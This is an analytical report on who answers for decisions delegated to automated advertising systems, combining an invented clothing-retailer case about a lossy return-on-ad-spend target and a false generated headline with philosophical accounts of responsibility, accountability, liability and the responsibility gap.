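# Who Answers for Decisions Delegated to Automated Systems: The Case of Advertising Platforms

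## How an advertising campaign is handed to a platform

Online advertising is largely automated. A company that wants to sell shoes on Google or Instagram no longer has to choose where its adverts appear or what to pay for each appearance. In an automated campaign, people set a goal and a budget, and software run by the seller of the advertising space chooses the audiences, bids, placements and often the advert itself. This is a form of delegation, in which one party gives another person or a system the power to decide within limits. It raises questions much older than software about who has to explain a bad result, who has to pay for it and who deserves the blame.

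An advertising campaign usually involves three parties. The client, or advertiser, is the company that pays for the adverts to promote its goods. It also has knowledge that outsiders lack, such as what each product costs to make and which statements about it are true. The agency is an outside firm that advises the client and manages its advertising accounts. The platform, such as Google or Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), sells the advertising space and runs the software that buys it for the client, so it is on both sides of the purchase. It also produces many of the figures that the client and agency use to judge the campaign.

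### What people supply

Performance Max, Google's main automated product, can place adverts from a single campaign on all of Google's channels, including Search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, people contribute the budget, the business goals and the conversions they want to measure. A conversion is the action the client is paying to bring about, normally a purchase in the case of a shop. Someone at the client or the agency has to add Google's code to the client's website so that Google can count these purchases.

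The advertiser next chooses a goal for the bidding. Google's *Guide to getting started with Performance Max (for new users)* says the software can seek either the most conversions or the highest total conversion value. If the goal is value, the advertiser may add a target return on ad spend (ROAS), which is the sales credited to advertising divided by the cost of the advertising. In an example from Search Engine Land, a return of 2.46 means $2.46 of revenue for every dollar spent. Google writes the ratio as a percentage, so the 500% target in its *About Target ROAS bidding* means five dollars of sales per advertising dollar. The target is an average across all purchases, so the software may pay a great deal for one sale and very little for another. The ratio also leaves out what the goods cost, unless the advertiser enters profit figures as its conversion values.

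The budget is normally a daily average, so the platform may spend more than that on a promising day and less on a slow one. Advertisers can instead set a total for the whole campaign.

The advertiser then supplies text, images, videos and, for a shop, a feed of its products. A shop with a feed can launch a campaign without supplying anything else, in which case Google may generate the adverts. Advertisers can add hints, such as lists of past customers or up to 50 themes that likely buyers search for. They can also stop particular search terms from triggering the adverts, using up to 10,000 "negative keywords" per campaign (Google, 2025). Since early 2026 advertisers everywhere have been able to write rules for generated copy in ordinary language. Search Engine Journal's *AI Max Brand Controls Expand, VRC Non-Skip Ads Go Global* gives the example of telling the system not to imply that products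 are cheap.

### What the software decides

Every time an advert could be shown to someone, Google runs an auction. The client's bid, the competitors' bids and a score for the advert's relevance all influence who wins. The software sets the client's bid. According to Google, the signals it uses include the person's device, browser and location, the time of day, and whether the person is on one of the client's remarketing lists (lists of people who have already visited the client's site or otherwise dealt with the client).

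The software uses the customer lists and audience descriptions that advertisers supply as starting points. It combines them with Google's own analysis of what people seem to want and looks for buyers beyond them. Under the location setting that Google recommends, a campaign aimed at the United States can also reach people elsewhere who have shown an interest in the country.

Google recommends Performance Max to advertisers who do not want to restrict where their adverts appear. They can still bar particular websites, apps and videos, but Google's *Performance Max campaign setup issues* warns that such exclusions may hurt performance and advises using them only to protect the brand. The exclusions apply to the whole account, so an agency cannot bar a website from one campaign and leave it open to another.

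The software can also choose what the advert says and where it leads. A setting called text customization lets it write headlines and descriptions from the client's web pages and existing adverts. Another, final URL expansion, lets it send people to a different page of the client's site from the one the advertiser chose, and write a new headline to match. It can also make videos, and Google warns that a generated video may show one product while the link leads to another. Advertisers can switch off final URL expansion. They can also review the generated texts and remove any they no longer want, but some people may already have seen them.

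Lastly, the software handles attribution, which means assigning credit for a sale to the adverts that came before it. Google describes its method as giving more credit to the contacts that did most to bring customers to a purchase. The platform makes this statistical judgement from its own data, and the result is weaker evidence than an experiment in which some people see the adverts and others do not.

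Meta is unusually explicit about how much an advertiser hands over to its equivalent, Advantage+. A campaign has Advantage+ status only if the software can move the budget between groups of adverts, widen the audience beyond the advertiser's own customer data, and pick placements across Meta's services (Meta, 2025). According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, excluding a placement within the campaign, for instance, changes the status to "disabled", though excluding it for the whole account does not. Meta describes a campaign with the status on as having reached an "optimal level of automation", so an advertiser who keeps one of these choices sees a label suggesting that doing so makes the campaign worse. That may be true of the results Meta measures, but the label also gives the advertiser a reason to hand over more.

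The learning phase also makes a new campaign harder to supervise. Google's *Create a Performance Max campaign* says that this phase typically lasts one to two weeks, and sometimes as long as six, and that results fluctuate during it. It asks advertisers to avoid frequent or large changes to budget, bidding or targeting until the phase ends. A client may therefore spend its whole first month's budget while being advised to leave the campaign alone.

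### Recommendation, decision and execution

When an agency proposes Performance Max to a client, it is making a recommendation, which is professional advice to take a course of action, given beforehand with stated reasons. The client makes the decision by agreeing. Execution is everything done afterward to carry out that decision, including the many small decisions involved. When agencies ran campaigns by hand, the client decided, and the agency made the recommendation and did most of the execution. In automated campaigns, the agency still makes the recommendation, but the platform does much of the execution.

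Digiday's *‘Trust becomes the product’* reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told marketers in May 2026: "You handle the strategy and define your goals. AI handles the optimization." Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that people using AI Max, a Google product for search adverts, now supply objectives, data and limits instead of working out keywords, bids and placements.

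Schindler's line is less clear in practice. Choosing between a bid of 40 cents and one of 45 is plainly optimisation. Writing a headline also counts as execution under the definition above, but it makes a public statement in the client's name, and few companies would have called that a detail when a copywriter did it. The agency also does more than pass on the platform's suggestions. One marketer told Digiday in 2025 that their agency was advising clients to leave Performance Max and was moving tens of millions of dollars elsewhere. Whether or not the advice was good, it was a recommendation in the full sense, because the agency could have recommended the opposite. It also seems to have been a minority position, though the sample is small. None of the 13 agency executives Digiday interviewed for the 2026 article reported clients pulling money out of Google over its lack of transparency.

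Platforms now make recommendations too. Ask Advisor, a conversational assistant inside Google Ads, is an AI agent in a limited sense. An AI agent is software that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Ask Advisor can complete several steps in a row, but it stops for consent before it changes the account. In Google's example, a user types a request to find new customers for hair care products, and the assistant collects the product details and sets up a campaign that is a few clicks from launch. The platform makes the recommendation and carries it out, while the person decides whether to accept it. Google tells users that they are responsible for checking the suggestions for accuracy and relevance before accepting them.

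Another Google feature, described in *About applying recommendations automatically*, lets an advertiser opt in once to chosen types of recommendation, which the software then applies as they arise. It can add keywords, widen targeting, change the bid strategy, or set and adjust the target return on ad spend, but it cannot raise the budget. The target return looks like the client's goal, and Schindler's division of labour would leave it to people, yet it can change without anyone at the client or the agency approving the new figure. Both can review the queued changes beforehand and the change history afterwards.

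Advertisers can also delegate campaigns to AI agents from outside the platform. These agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude use other companies' tools. Amazon opened its advertising system to such agents in February 2026, and according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* they can create campaigns and manage billing. Meta followed in April. By July, any developer with a Meta app could build a product whose agents create, edit and delete campaigns (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*).

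Somebody has to choose the settings that determine what such an agent may do. Levitan and Patel describe rules that limit an agent to reading data or require approval for its changes, and they suggest loosening the rules as confidence grows. An agency can apply one set of rules to every account it manages. Rijo (2026) reports in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* that the social network X lets agents make changes to live accounts, but keeps any campaign an agent creates paused until a person activates it.

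Google has been more cautious. Its official connector could only read accounts until November 2, 2026, when a new version added tools that create advert texts and images, upload videos and manage labels. The connector still could not change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords. This places a hard limit on what the software can do with the client's money, meaning a limit that the system enforces rather than an instruction the software may fail to follow. However, the new tools were on by default, and Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that Google's guide still described the connector as read-only. An agency that had approved the connector based on that description could have delegated more than it realized.

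Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* describes how this looks on an ordinary morning. Its author runs a company that sells such tools and so has an interest in how they are portrayed. An agency worker asks Claude which accounts are overspending, then tells it to pause two groups of adverts for one client and draft a note explaining why. A person at the agency still makes the decision, but the client hears of it afterwards, and the agent that made the change also drafts the explanation.

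### An invented example: the clothing retailer

In this invented example, a clothing retailer has a 30% margin, meaning it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for the goods. It has $100,000 a month to spend on advertising. Its agency recommends an automated campaign with a target return on ad spend of 4, or $4 of sales for each advertising dollar. The agency explains that, at a 30% margin, each advertising dollar must bring in about $3.33 of sales (1 ÷ 0.30) to cover its cost. The retailer agrees, the agency sets up the campaign, and the platform's software runs it.

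At the end of the month the platform reports $400,000 of sales. The campaign spent $100,000, so its return is 4, which meets the target. The margin on $400,000 is $120,000. After the cost of the advertising, the retailer appears to have made a profit of $20,000.

Now suppose that half of the buyers would have bought anyway, and that they spent as much on average as the others. Only $200,000 of the $400,000 in reported sales is then incremental, meaning that it would not have happened without the advertising. At a 30% margin, those incremental sales earn the retailer $60,000. The advertising cost $100,000, so the campaign left the retailer $40,000 worse off than if it had not advertised.

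The $60,000 difference between the apparent profit and the real loss is the margin on sales that the retailer would have made without the advertising. The platform's report included it as a gain from advertising. Every statement in the report could still be true, since those customers may well have seen an advert and then bought something.

One can put the calculation in general form. Let *S* be the advertising spend, *R* the reported return, *m* the margin and *i* the share of reported sales that are incremental. The gain or loss from the campaign is then

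*S* × (*m* × *i* × *R* − 1).

With the retailer's figures, this is $100,000 × (0.30 × 0.5 × 4 − 1), again a loss of $40,000. The campaign breaks even when *i* is 1 ÷ (0.30 × 4), or about 83%, so it loses money if more than one dollar in six of the reported sales would have come in anyway. The agency's target therefore had much less room for error than comparing 4 with 3.33 would lead one to think. If only half the sales are incremental, the retailer needs a reported return of about 6.7 to break even.

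Half is an assumption, and the real share will differ between businesses, but it could plausibly be high, because software that looks for likely purchases will tend to find people who have already decided to buy. Somebody who searches for the retailer's name is a good prospect, and Google acknowledges that Performance Max adverts can appear on searches for the client's own brand unless the advertiser excludes them. People on remarketing lists are similar. On Meta, an advertiser can cap spending on existing customers, but only by building separate groups of adverts for existing and new customers.

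The retailer could have estimated the incremental sales with a conversion lift study, in which the platform withholds the adverts from a randomly chosen group of people and compares their purchases with those of people who could see them. Google lowered the minimum spending for such studies in 2025, and Meta lets connected AI agents set them up. In the invented case, nobody ordered one. The agency had not proposed a study, the retailer had not asked for one, and the platform's report showed that the campaign was on target.

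In the same month, the software also generates the headline "100% recycled cotton" from a page on the retailer's website that describes a shirt as containing recycled cotton. The shirt is only 40% recycled cotton, so the headline is false, and consumer law where the retailer trades forbids it. Nobody at the retailer or the agency wrote the headline or read it before it ran. The agency had left text generation switched on because the platform recommended it, and the retailer had never heard of the setting.

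The campaign's two failures differ in who was harmed and how they arose. The $40,000 was a private loss to the client, and it arose because the software did what people had asked, pursuing a target that somebody had recommended and somebody else had accepted. The headline misled members of the public who had no part in the arrangement, and no person chose it; it was produced while the campaign was being carried out. The contract terms that the client and the agency accepted from the platform bear on who answers for each failure, but they may not settle either question.

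## Responsible, accountable, liable, to blame: what each word asks

The sentence "the advertiser is responsible for the headline" has at least four meanings. It can mean that checking the recycled-cotton claim was the retailer's job, that the retailer owes somebody an explanation, that it must pay, or that it deserves the blame. More loosely, it can mean only that the retailer was one of the causes. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The duty to explain is called accountability, and the legal duty to pay or put things right is called liability. In ordinary English, "responsibility" covers all of these meanings. In the narrow sense, it is the moral relation between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting.

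### Hart's sea captain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several of these meanings in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he was drunk every night of his last voyage, and the ship was lost. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. He insisted that winter storms were responsible for the loss. The courts still held him responsible for the deaths and the lost property, and Hart adds that he is also morally responsible. Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses Hart found in the story: role, capacity, causal and liability responsibility.

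Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. For Hart, even two friends on a climbing trip have roles if they agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But he doubted that ordering a soldier to pick up one piece of litter gives him a "responsibility", because the word suggests something that needs attention over time. By this test, looking after the retailer's account is one of the agency's responsibilities, while pausing a particular advert is just a task.

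People, storms and machines can all have causal responsibility. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. For the headline, the set includes the words on the retailer's web page, the agency's decision to leave text generation on, the platform's decision to build and recommend the feature, and the software's output. If any one of these had been missing, the rest would not have produced the headline. The three companies and the software therefore all helped to cause it, so causation is a poor way to choose among them.

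Hart noticed that tense often marks the difference. "She was responsible for the accident", said of a living person, usually means that she caused it, while "she is responsible for it" means that she is open to blame or legal consequences. "The software was responsible for the headline" is true and unremarkable, but "the software is responsible for the headline" is a much stranger claim.

Part of the strangeness comes from capacity responsibility, the ordinary adult abilities to understand what law and morality require, reason about it and act accordingly. Nobody needs to mention these abilities when discussing the account manager, the agency employee who set up the retailer's campaign.

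In Hart's scheme, a person has liability responsibility, legal or moral, when they meet the conditions for punishment, for a duty to pay, or for blame. Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives three conditions for moral blame: the person could understand and control their behaviour, did something wrong or neglected a duty, and thereby caused harm. A bank guard who forgets to check a door and so lets in a burglar meets all three. Porter and colleagues also require that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. An account manager who knew that the software sometimes overstated the claims on a web page could have foreseen the headline, but one in their first week with the product perhaps could not.

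### Having to explain

Hart did not treat accountability as a separate sense of responsibility. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks this reflects too much interest in who suffers the consequences. For Gardner, the basic form of responsibility is the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. The account manager offers a justification by arguing that generated text was worth the risk. Admitting that it was wrong to leave it on, but explaining that there was good reason to be confused about what the setting did, is an excuse. Either answer can be a bad one. The question "why did you leave it on?" would still make sense if nobody were going to be fined or dismissed.

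Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, is more concerned with the arrangements under which people have to give such answers. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a professional body or a boss. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens includes consequences in the definition, though some writers would leave them out, because otherwise an actor could hand over information without committing itself to anything.

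Bovens was writing about public bodies, chiefly in the European Union, but the definition applies fairly easily to advertising. The agency is an actor and the client is a forum, since the client can ask why the campaign lost money, reject the answer and hire somebody else. The relationship between the client and the platform is less clear. Google's change history lets a client see what the software altered, but Bovens would call that transparency, which gives a forum information but doesn't create one. A small retailer can take its budget elsewhere, but whether anybody at the platform has to explain the headline to it depends on the contract and the law.

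There can also be several forums. The retailer's directors want to know what the campaign earned, while a consumer regulator wants to know whether the claim was true, and an agency could satisfy one and fail the other. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The reverse is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that an outsider cannot tell whom to question. A forum can then treat the organisation as a single actor, start with whoever is at the top, hold any member to account, or work out what each person did. Bovens thinks the last approach is the fairest, and medical tribunals use it with doctors. It is also the slowest, so a client that has lost $40,000 will probably call the head of the agency instead.

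The philosopher David Shoemaker uses "accountability" in a different sense. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that moral responsibility comes in the three forms named in the title, a theory he developed in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to Talbert's (2016) review of that book, attributability concerns what an act shows about someone's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the person's judgement in choosing one course over another, and calls for approval or disapproval. Accountability concerns the person's regard for others, and calls for gratitude or anger. Shoemaker separates the three because some people qualify for one response and not another. For example, a psychopath may deserve disdain for being cruel but cannot grasp what an angry victim is demanding.

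All three can apply to the account manager. The question "Why did you leave the setting on instead of turning it off?" requests a judgement between alternatives. If the manager clicked through the defaults on one busy afternoon, the lapse is little evidence of their character, though doing the same after several complaints would be stronger evidence. A customer's anger would be fitting if the manager knew the claims might be false and did not care who believed them.

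Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker, thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. They also disagree about attributability. Shoemaker gives the example of a mother who cannot stop caring for a son she knows to be a murderer, and holds that her caring reflects on her although she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that she does have reasons, in the history she shares with her son. The dispute matters less for commercial decisions, because people normally make them for reasons they can be asked about. An agency that cannot give any reasons has a problem on either view.

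Shoemaker uses "accountability" for a moral condition of a person, and Bovens uses it for an arrangement between parties. The account manager could deserve a customer's anger without having to appear before anyone. From here on, this report uses the word in Bovens's sense.

### Having to pay

Liability can depend on fault or be strict. Negligence is the main fault-based form in common-law countries such as England, the United States and India. According to Porter and colleagues, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to act with the skill and attention expected of a competent person in that position. The claimant must also show that the defendant breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that kind of harm.

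Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness or other fault, but usually still has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. The standard example is liability for defective products. Many regulatory offences work in a similar way, since the prosecution need not prove any guilty state of mind. Johnson describes strict liability as applying to someone with no causal connection to the harm, but Johnson's own example is a company that made a defective product, and making the product is surely a causal connection.

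Suppose a customer paid extra for the shirt because of the headline. Under a fault-based rule, the retailer can argue that it hired a competent agency and had no reason to suspect a problem. That argument is no defence under a strict rule, because the retailer's advert contained a false claim.

The $40,000 loss is different because the retailer has already borne it. Whether anybody owes the retailer money back depends first on what the agency promised. If the agency had guaranteed a reported return of 4, it would have kept its promise and the retailer would be just as badly off. If it promised only competent advice, the retailer would have to show that a competent agency would have asked how many of the sales were incremental.

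### The retailer's headline, party by party

The table applies these notions to the false headline. Several entries are conditional because they depend on a contract, a law or a fact that the example does not specify.

| | Helped to cause it? | Had the job of preventing it? | Must explain it? | Must pay for it? | Deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes. Its page supplied the words and its money ran the advert | Yes. It knew what the shirt was made of | Yes, to customers and any regulator | Yes under a strict rule. Under a fault-based rule, only if careless | Little, if it had no reason to know about the setting |
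| Agency | Yes. It left text generation on | Yes, as manager of the settings | Yes, to the client | If it broke its contract or was negligent | Yes, if it had no system for checking generated text |
| Account manager | Yes, by setting up the campaign | Only as far as the agency gave them the job and the time | Yes, to the agency | Possibly, though the claimant will more likely pursue the employer | Depends on what they knew and could have done |
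| Platform | Yes. It built and recommended the feature | For the feature's general reliability, at least arguably | To regulators and courts. To the client, it depends on the contract | Depends on the contract and the law | Yes, if it knew such errors were common and recommended the feature anyway |
| Software | Yes. It wrote the headline | It had a task but no duty | No | No | No |

Most of the blame for the $40,000 moves to the agency, which recommended the target without mentioning customers who would have bought anyway. The retailer might reasonably have asked about its regular customers, but it was paying the agency partly to think of such things. No regulator has an obvious reason to get involved.

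### Paying without fault, and explaining without fault

A payment is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose the agency had trained its staff well, checked their work and forbidden generated text, and the account manager switched it on anyway. A court may still make the agency pay for its employee's negligence, even though its directors did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Gardner points out that an insurer can owe money for storm damage when nobody has done wrong at all.

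A careful firm may still have more to answer for than money. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that many responsibilities are for outcomes as well as efforts. Parents have to make sure their children are fed, not just try to feed them. The retailer seems to have a similar responsibility to its customers. It owes them a true description of the shirt. If it took reasonable care, that helps explain a false description, but the customers still haven't received the true one they were owed.

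Now suppose the account manager reviewed the generated texts every morning, and the headline appeared at noon and ran until the next review. The agency had considered that schedule adequate, and most people would have agreed before the event. The manager must still explain to the agency what happened, and the agency must explain it to the client, though neither has clearly done anything wrong. This can feel unfair to the manager, because being asked to explain looks like being accused. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes culpability, which people want to avoid, from a moral duty to answer "why" questions, which it treats as part of living with others and understanding one's own actions. That duty is easier to accept in an agency that does not dismiss people for honest answers.

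The software is the reverse case, because it produced the false words but cannot be held to account. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI as a legal person, so it cannot have legal duties or owe damages. They also hold that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers deny that it is a moral agent on the grounds that it lacks consciousness or understanding. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, allows that some future system might bear a little responsibility.

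An assistant such as Claude can write an explanation of why it paused an advert, and the explanation may be accurate and useful. In Bovens's terms it is information for the forum, because the client cannot fine the assistant or end its career, and whoever runs the account still has to explain why the assistant had the power to pause adverts. Switching the software off protects future customers but does not make anyone answer to those already affected.

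"The algorithm did it" is therefore like the captain's remark about the storms. It can be true about the cause and still leave open what everybody else should have done. The comparison is limited because people designed the software, sold it and turned it on. Some philosophers still argue that automation can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.

### Before the harm and after it

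Accountability, liability and blame mostly concern what has already happened, while role responsibility concerns what somebody must do or prevent in the future. *Understanding Moral Responsibility in Automated Decision-Making* (Berber and Mijić, 2024) connects the two with the example of another sea captain, who can delegate much of the work but must still see to it that the passengers arrive safely. If the captain neglects this duty, people can blame him afterwards.

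In the retailer's case, nobody had carefully defined the forward-looking duties. The retailer didn't know about the text-generation setting, and the agency, which did, may not have known the fabric as well as the retailer. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty should be clearly stated, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. "The account manager checks all adverts" is clear enough, but it may fail the other tests if the software produces hundreds of texts a week and the agency pays the manager to handle thirty accounts. To make the duty workable, the retailer might supply a list of permitted claims about each fabric, and the agency might switch off text generation for products without one.

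Leaving the job unassigned would not excuse everybody. Porter and colleagues allow that a person can fall short of a general standard of care even if no one gave them the specific duty. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that role responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, and something similar seems reasonable here. The agency could change the setting, but the retailer had not heard of it and so in practice could not. The agency therefore has more to explain about why the setting was on.

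Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for a theory of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the view, which Moritz Schlick defended in 1930, that the purpose of blame and punishment is to influence future behaviour. On that view, the agency might dismiss the account manager to make other staff more careful. Critics object that this reasoning could, in unusual cases, justify treating someone as guilty when everyone knows they are innocent. Dismissing the manager might work, for example, even though they checked the adverts every morning and did nothing to deserve it.

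## Whether automation can leave a harm nobody is responsible for

Suppose everyone connected with the false headline had been as careful as that account manager. The retailer's web page was accurate, the agency had tested the text generator before using it for clients, and the platform's engineers had seen no sign that it exaggerated. Customers would still have read a false claim about the shirt, and it would be hard to say whom they should blame.

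In 2004 Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, argued that learning machines would make such cases increasingly common. The argument drew little notice at first, but researchers were debating it vigorously by the time The Irish Times (2023) profiled him.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes on control and responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, where a sandstorm hides the ground and signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle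 falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

The argument about learning machines usually runs like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Some of the things a learning system does are beyond the control and foresight of both its maker and its user.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
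4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias argues only for the first two premises. The third comes from later writers such as Robert Sparrow, who wrote about autonomous weapons. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Sparrow thinks such a weapon has too little autonomy to be responsible itself, but enough to excuse its developers and commanders. The argument needs a claim like this because otherwise the machine itself could be responsible.

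The case for the second premise rests on how these systems learn. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights, and people can discover what it will do only by testing it. Some systems also keep learning in use by trial and error, so a designer who removed every chance of error would also stop the learning.

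One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. The maker might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but could not have predicted this particular wait. The retailer's campaign is similar, because its software is also set to meet an average, the target return on ad spend, and its results fluctuate while it learns.

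Matthias doubts that human supervision can solve the problem, because a machine may act too fast for a person to follow or have information the person lacks. A cancer-detection system built for places without a pathologist would have no purpose if a pathologist had to confirm each result. He also does not think modern societies can give up such systems.

### Control over the result and control over the choice

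Matthias applies the argument to legal liability as well as moral responsibility. It fails for strict liability, which does not require fault, but Goetze (2022) points out in *Mind the Gap* that this leaves open whether anyone is morally responsible.

The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) disputes the first premise with the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at the moment of the collision. Most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew about the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to take it. Control over that earlier choice seems to be enough for responsibility.

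Matthias might reply that the driver could have taken a taxi, while a society that needs traffic control or medical diagnosis may have no safe alternative to a learning system. This argument has some force for air traffic control but very little for advertising. The retailer's headline came from a setting that the agency could have switched off in a minute.

The second premise depends on what a person has to foresee. An agency can foresee that a text generator will sometimes overstate a claim, even though nobody could have predicted that it would write those particular words about that shirt. Suppose the agency knows that this happens in one headline out of 200, and the software writes 400 headlines a week for its clients. The agency should expect about two false headlines a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is about 87% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰).

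Matthias anticipates an appeal to statistics and replies that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, that does not guarantee against errors. This is true, but responsibility does not usually require a guarantee. Someone who accepts a 3% failure rate has accepted some failures, and other people can ask whether that was reasonable.

Foresight can also be stretched too far. "Something may go wrong" is foreseeable for any action, and if that were enough, everybody would be responsible for everything. A reasonable test is whether the foreseen kind of harm is specific enough for somebody to guard against it. False claims about fabric meet this test, since a list of permitted claims would help to prevent them. But if the software pairs a harmless photograph with a harmless phrase, and the combination reminds people in one small town of a recent death, it is hard to think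 of a precaution the agency should have taken. The handbook chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when the consequences are truly unforeseeable, and this looks like an example.

A few philosophers reject the third premise. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that a system trained with rewards and penalties may respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze compares this to retraining a dangerous dog, which may work well without anyone holding the dog morally responsible.

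### Porter's delegation argument

Porter accepts that people may lack control and foresight when an autonomous system causes harm, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over how the assistant does it. Losing that control is part of delegating, so it is a poor excuse for someone who chose to delegate.

Three features of delegation connect the result to the person who delegated. That person deliberately starts the process, the system does the work in their place, and it does so with their authority. Starting a process is not enough by itself to make someone responsible for the result. For example, somebody who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter thinks the other two features, substitution and authority, make the outcome as attributable to the person who delegated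 as if they had acted personally.

Porter finds such people at three levels: the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system, and the developers who set its goals and limits. In the retailer's case, the account manager handed over the writing of headlines, using authority the retailer had given the agency. The platform's engineers set the limits on what the software could write. No regulator in the example approved it. The headline can therefore be judged morally as something that both the retailer's side and the platform's side did.

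Porter treats blame as a separate step. Negligent people deserve blame, but careful people may deserve it too if their reason for delegating was not good enough to justify the risk to others. Diagnosing an illness might be a good enough reason. Porter contrasts this with a woman whose self-driving car hits a child while taking her to the supermarket. She was using the car largely for convenience and because she enjoys the technology.

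The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second seems too severe for ordinary commerce. Selling shirts is morally neutral at best, and Porter says that imposing risks on others for one's own profit shows too little regard for them. The agency would then deserve blame for every false automated headline, however carefully it had checked its work. A shop would likewise deserve blame if its delivery van had an unavoidable accident. Porter's examples mostly involve serious harm, such as injury or trauma, where a strict standard is easier to defend. For the headline, it seems fairer to ask whether anyone was careless.

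The retailer that lost $40,000 had itself delegated the campaign, and people may generally gamble with their own money. But it took this gamble on the agency's advice, without knowing how much the result depended on customers who would have bought anyway. The agency's recommendation is therefore the choice that most needs justification.

Porter builds on the work of Ezio Di Nucci, who claims that people who delegate keep all their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher disagrees in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may be right to call in an arbitrator, and they are not to blame if the arbitrator divides it badly. That seems correct, but the arbitrator can explain the decision and take criticism for it, so the farmers have passed some responsibility to somebody else. An agency that delegates to software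 has nobody to pass responsibility to, except perhaps the company that built it.

### Responsibility without blame

Goetze instead accepts that nobody may be blameworthy. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but other people expect them to apologise, help clean up and check that the cousin is unhurt. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves.

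Goetze explains this by what he calls moral entanglement. The parents helped shape the child, so nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins. Computing professionals are entangled with their systems in a similar way, because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when the system is ready. Goetze includes the people who deploy a system, since they influence what it has to respond to. They should therefore take responsibility for the harm, for example by explaining what happened, compensating the victims or changing the system.

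This fits the agency well, since it chose the settings and the client knows the campaign as the agency's work. However, Goetze also holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. That is plausible for parents but odd for paid work, because an account manager who loves the job would owe the client more than a bored colleague who left the same setting on. For professionals, it seems better to base the duty on what they agreed to do.

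Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the duty required. The main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the child's parents again if he told them the accident had nothing to do with him.

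This draws on an idea from Gardner. If a parent has a good reason to take the children to the beach but doesn't, that reason still gives them reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. On this view, the retailer failed to give customers a true description, so it should correct the description and deal fairly with anyone who relied on it. Shoemaker would disagree about the lorry driver, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. That objection has less force against the agency, which did make a judgement when it left text generation on.

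Goetze and Kiener are still discussing responsibility, though what they describe may seem milder than blame. Matthias says that calling people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that reactions such as resentment and praise are fitting. The account manager can explain why the setting was on, so there is no gap in the first sense, even if there is one in the second.

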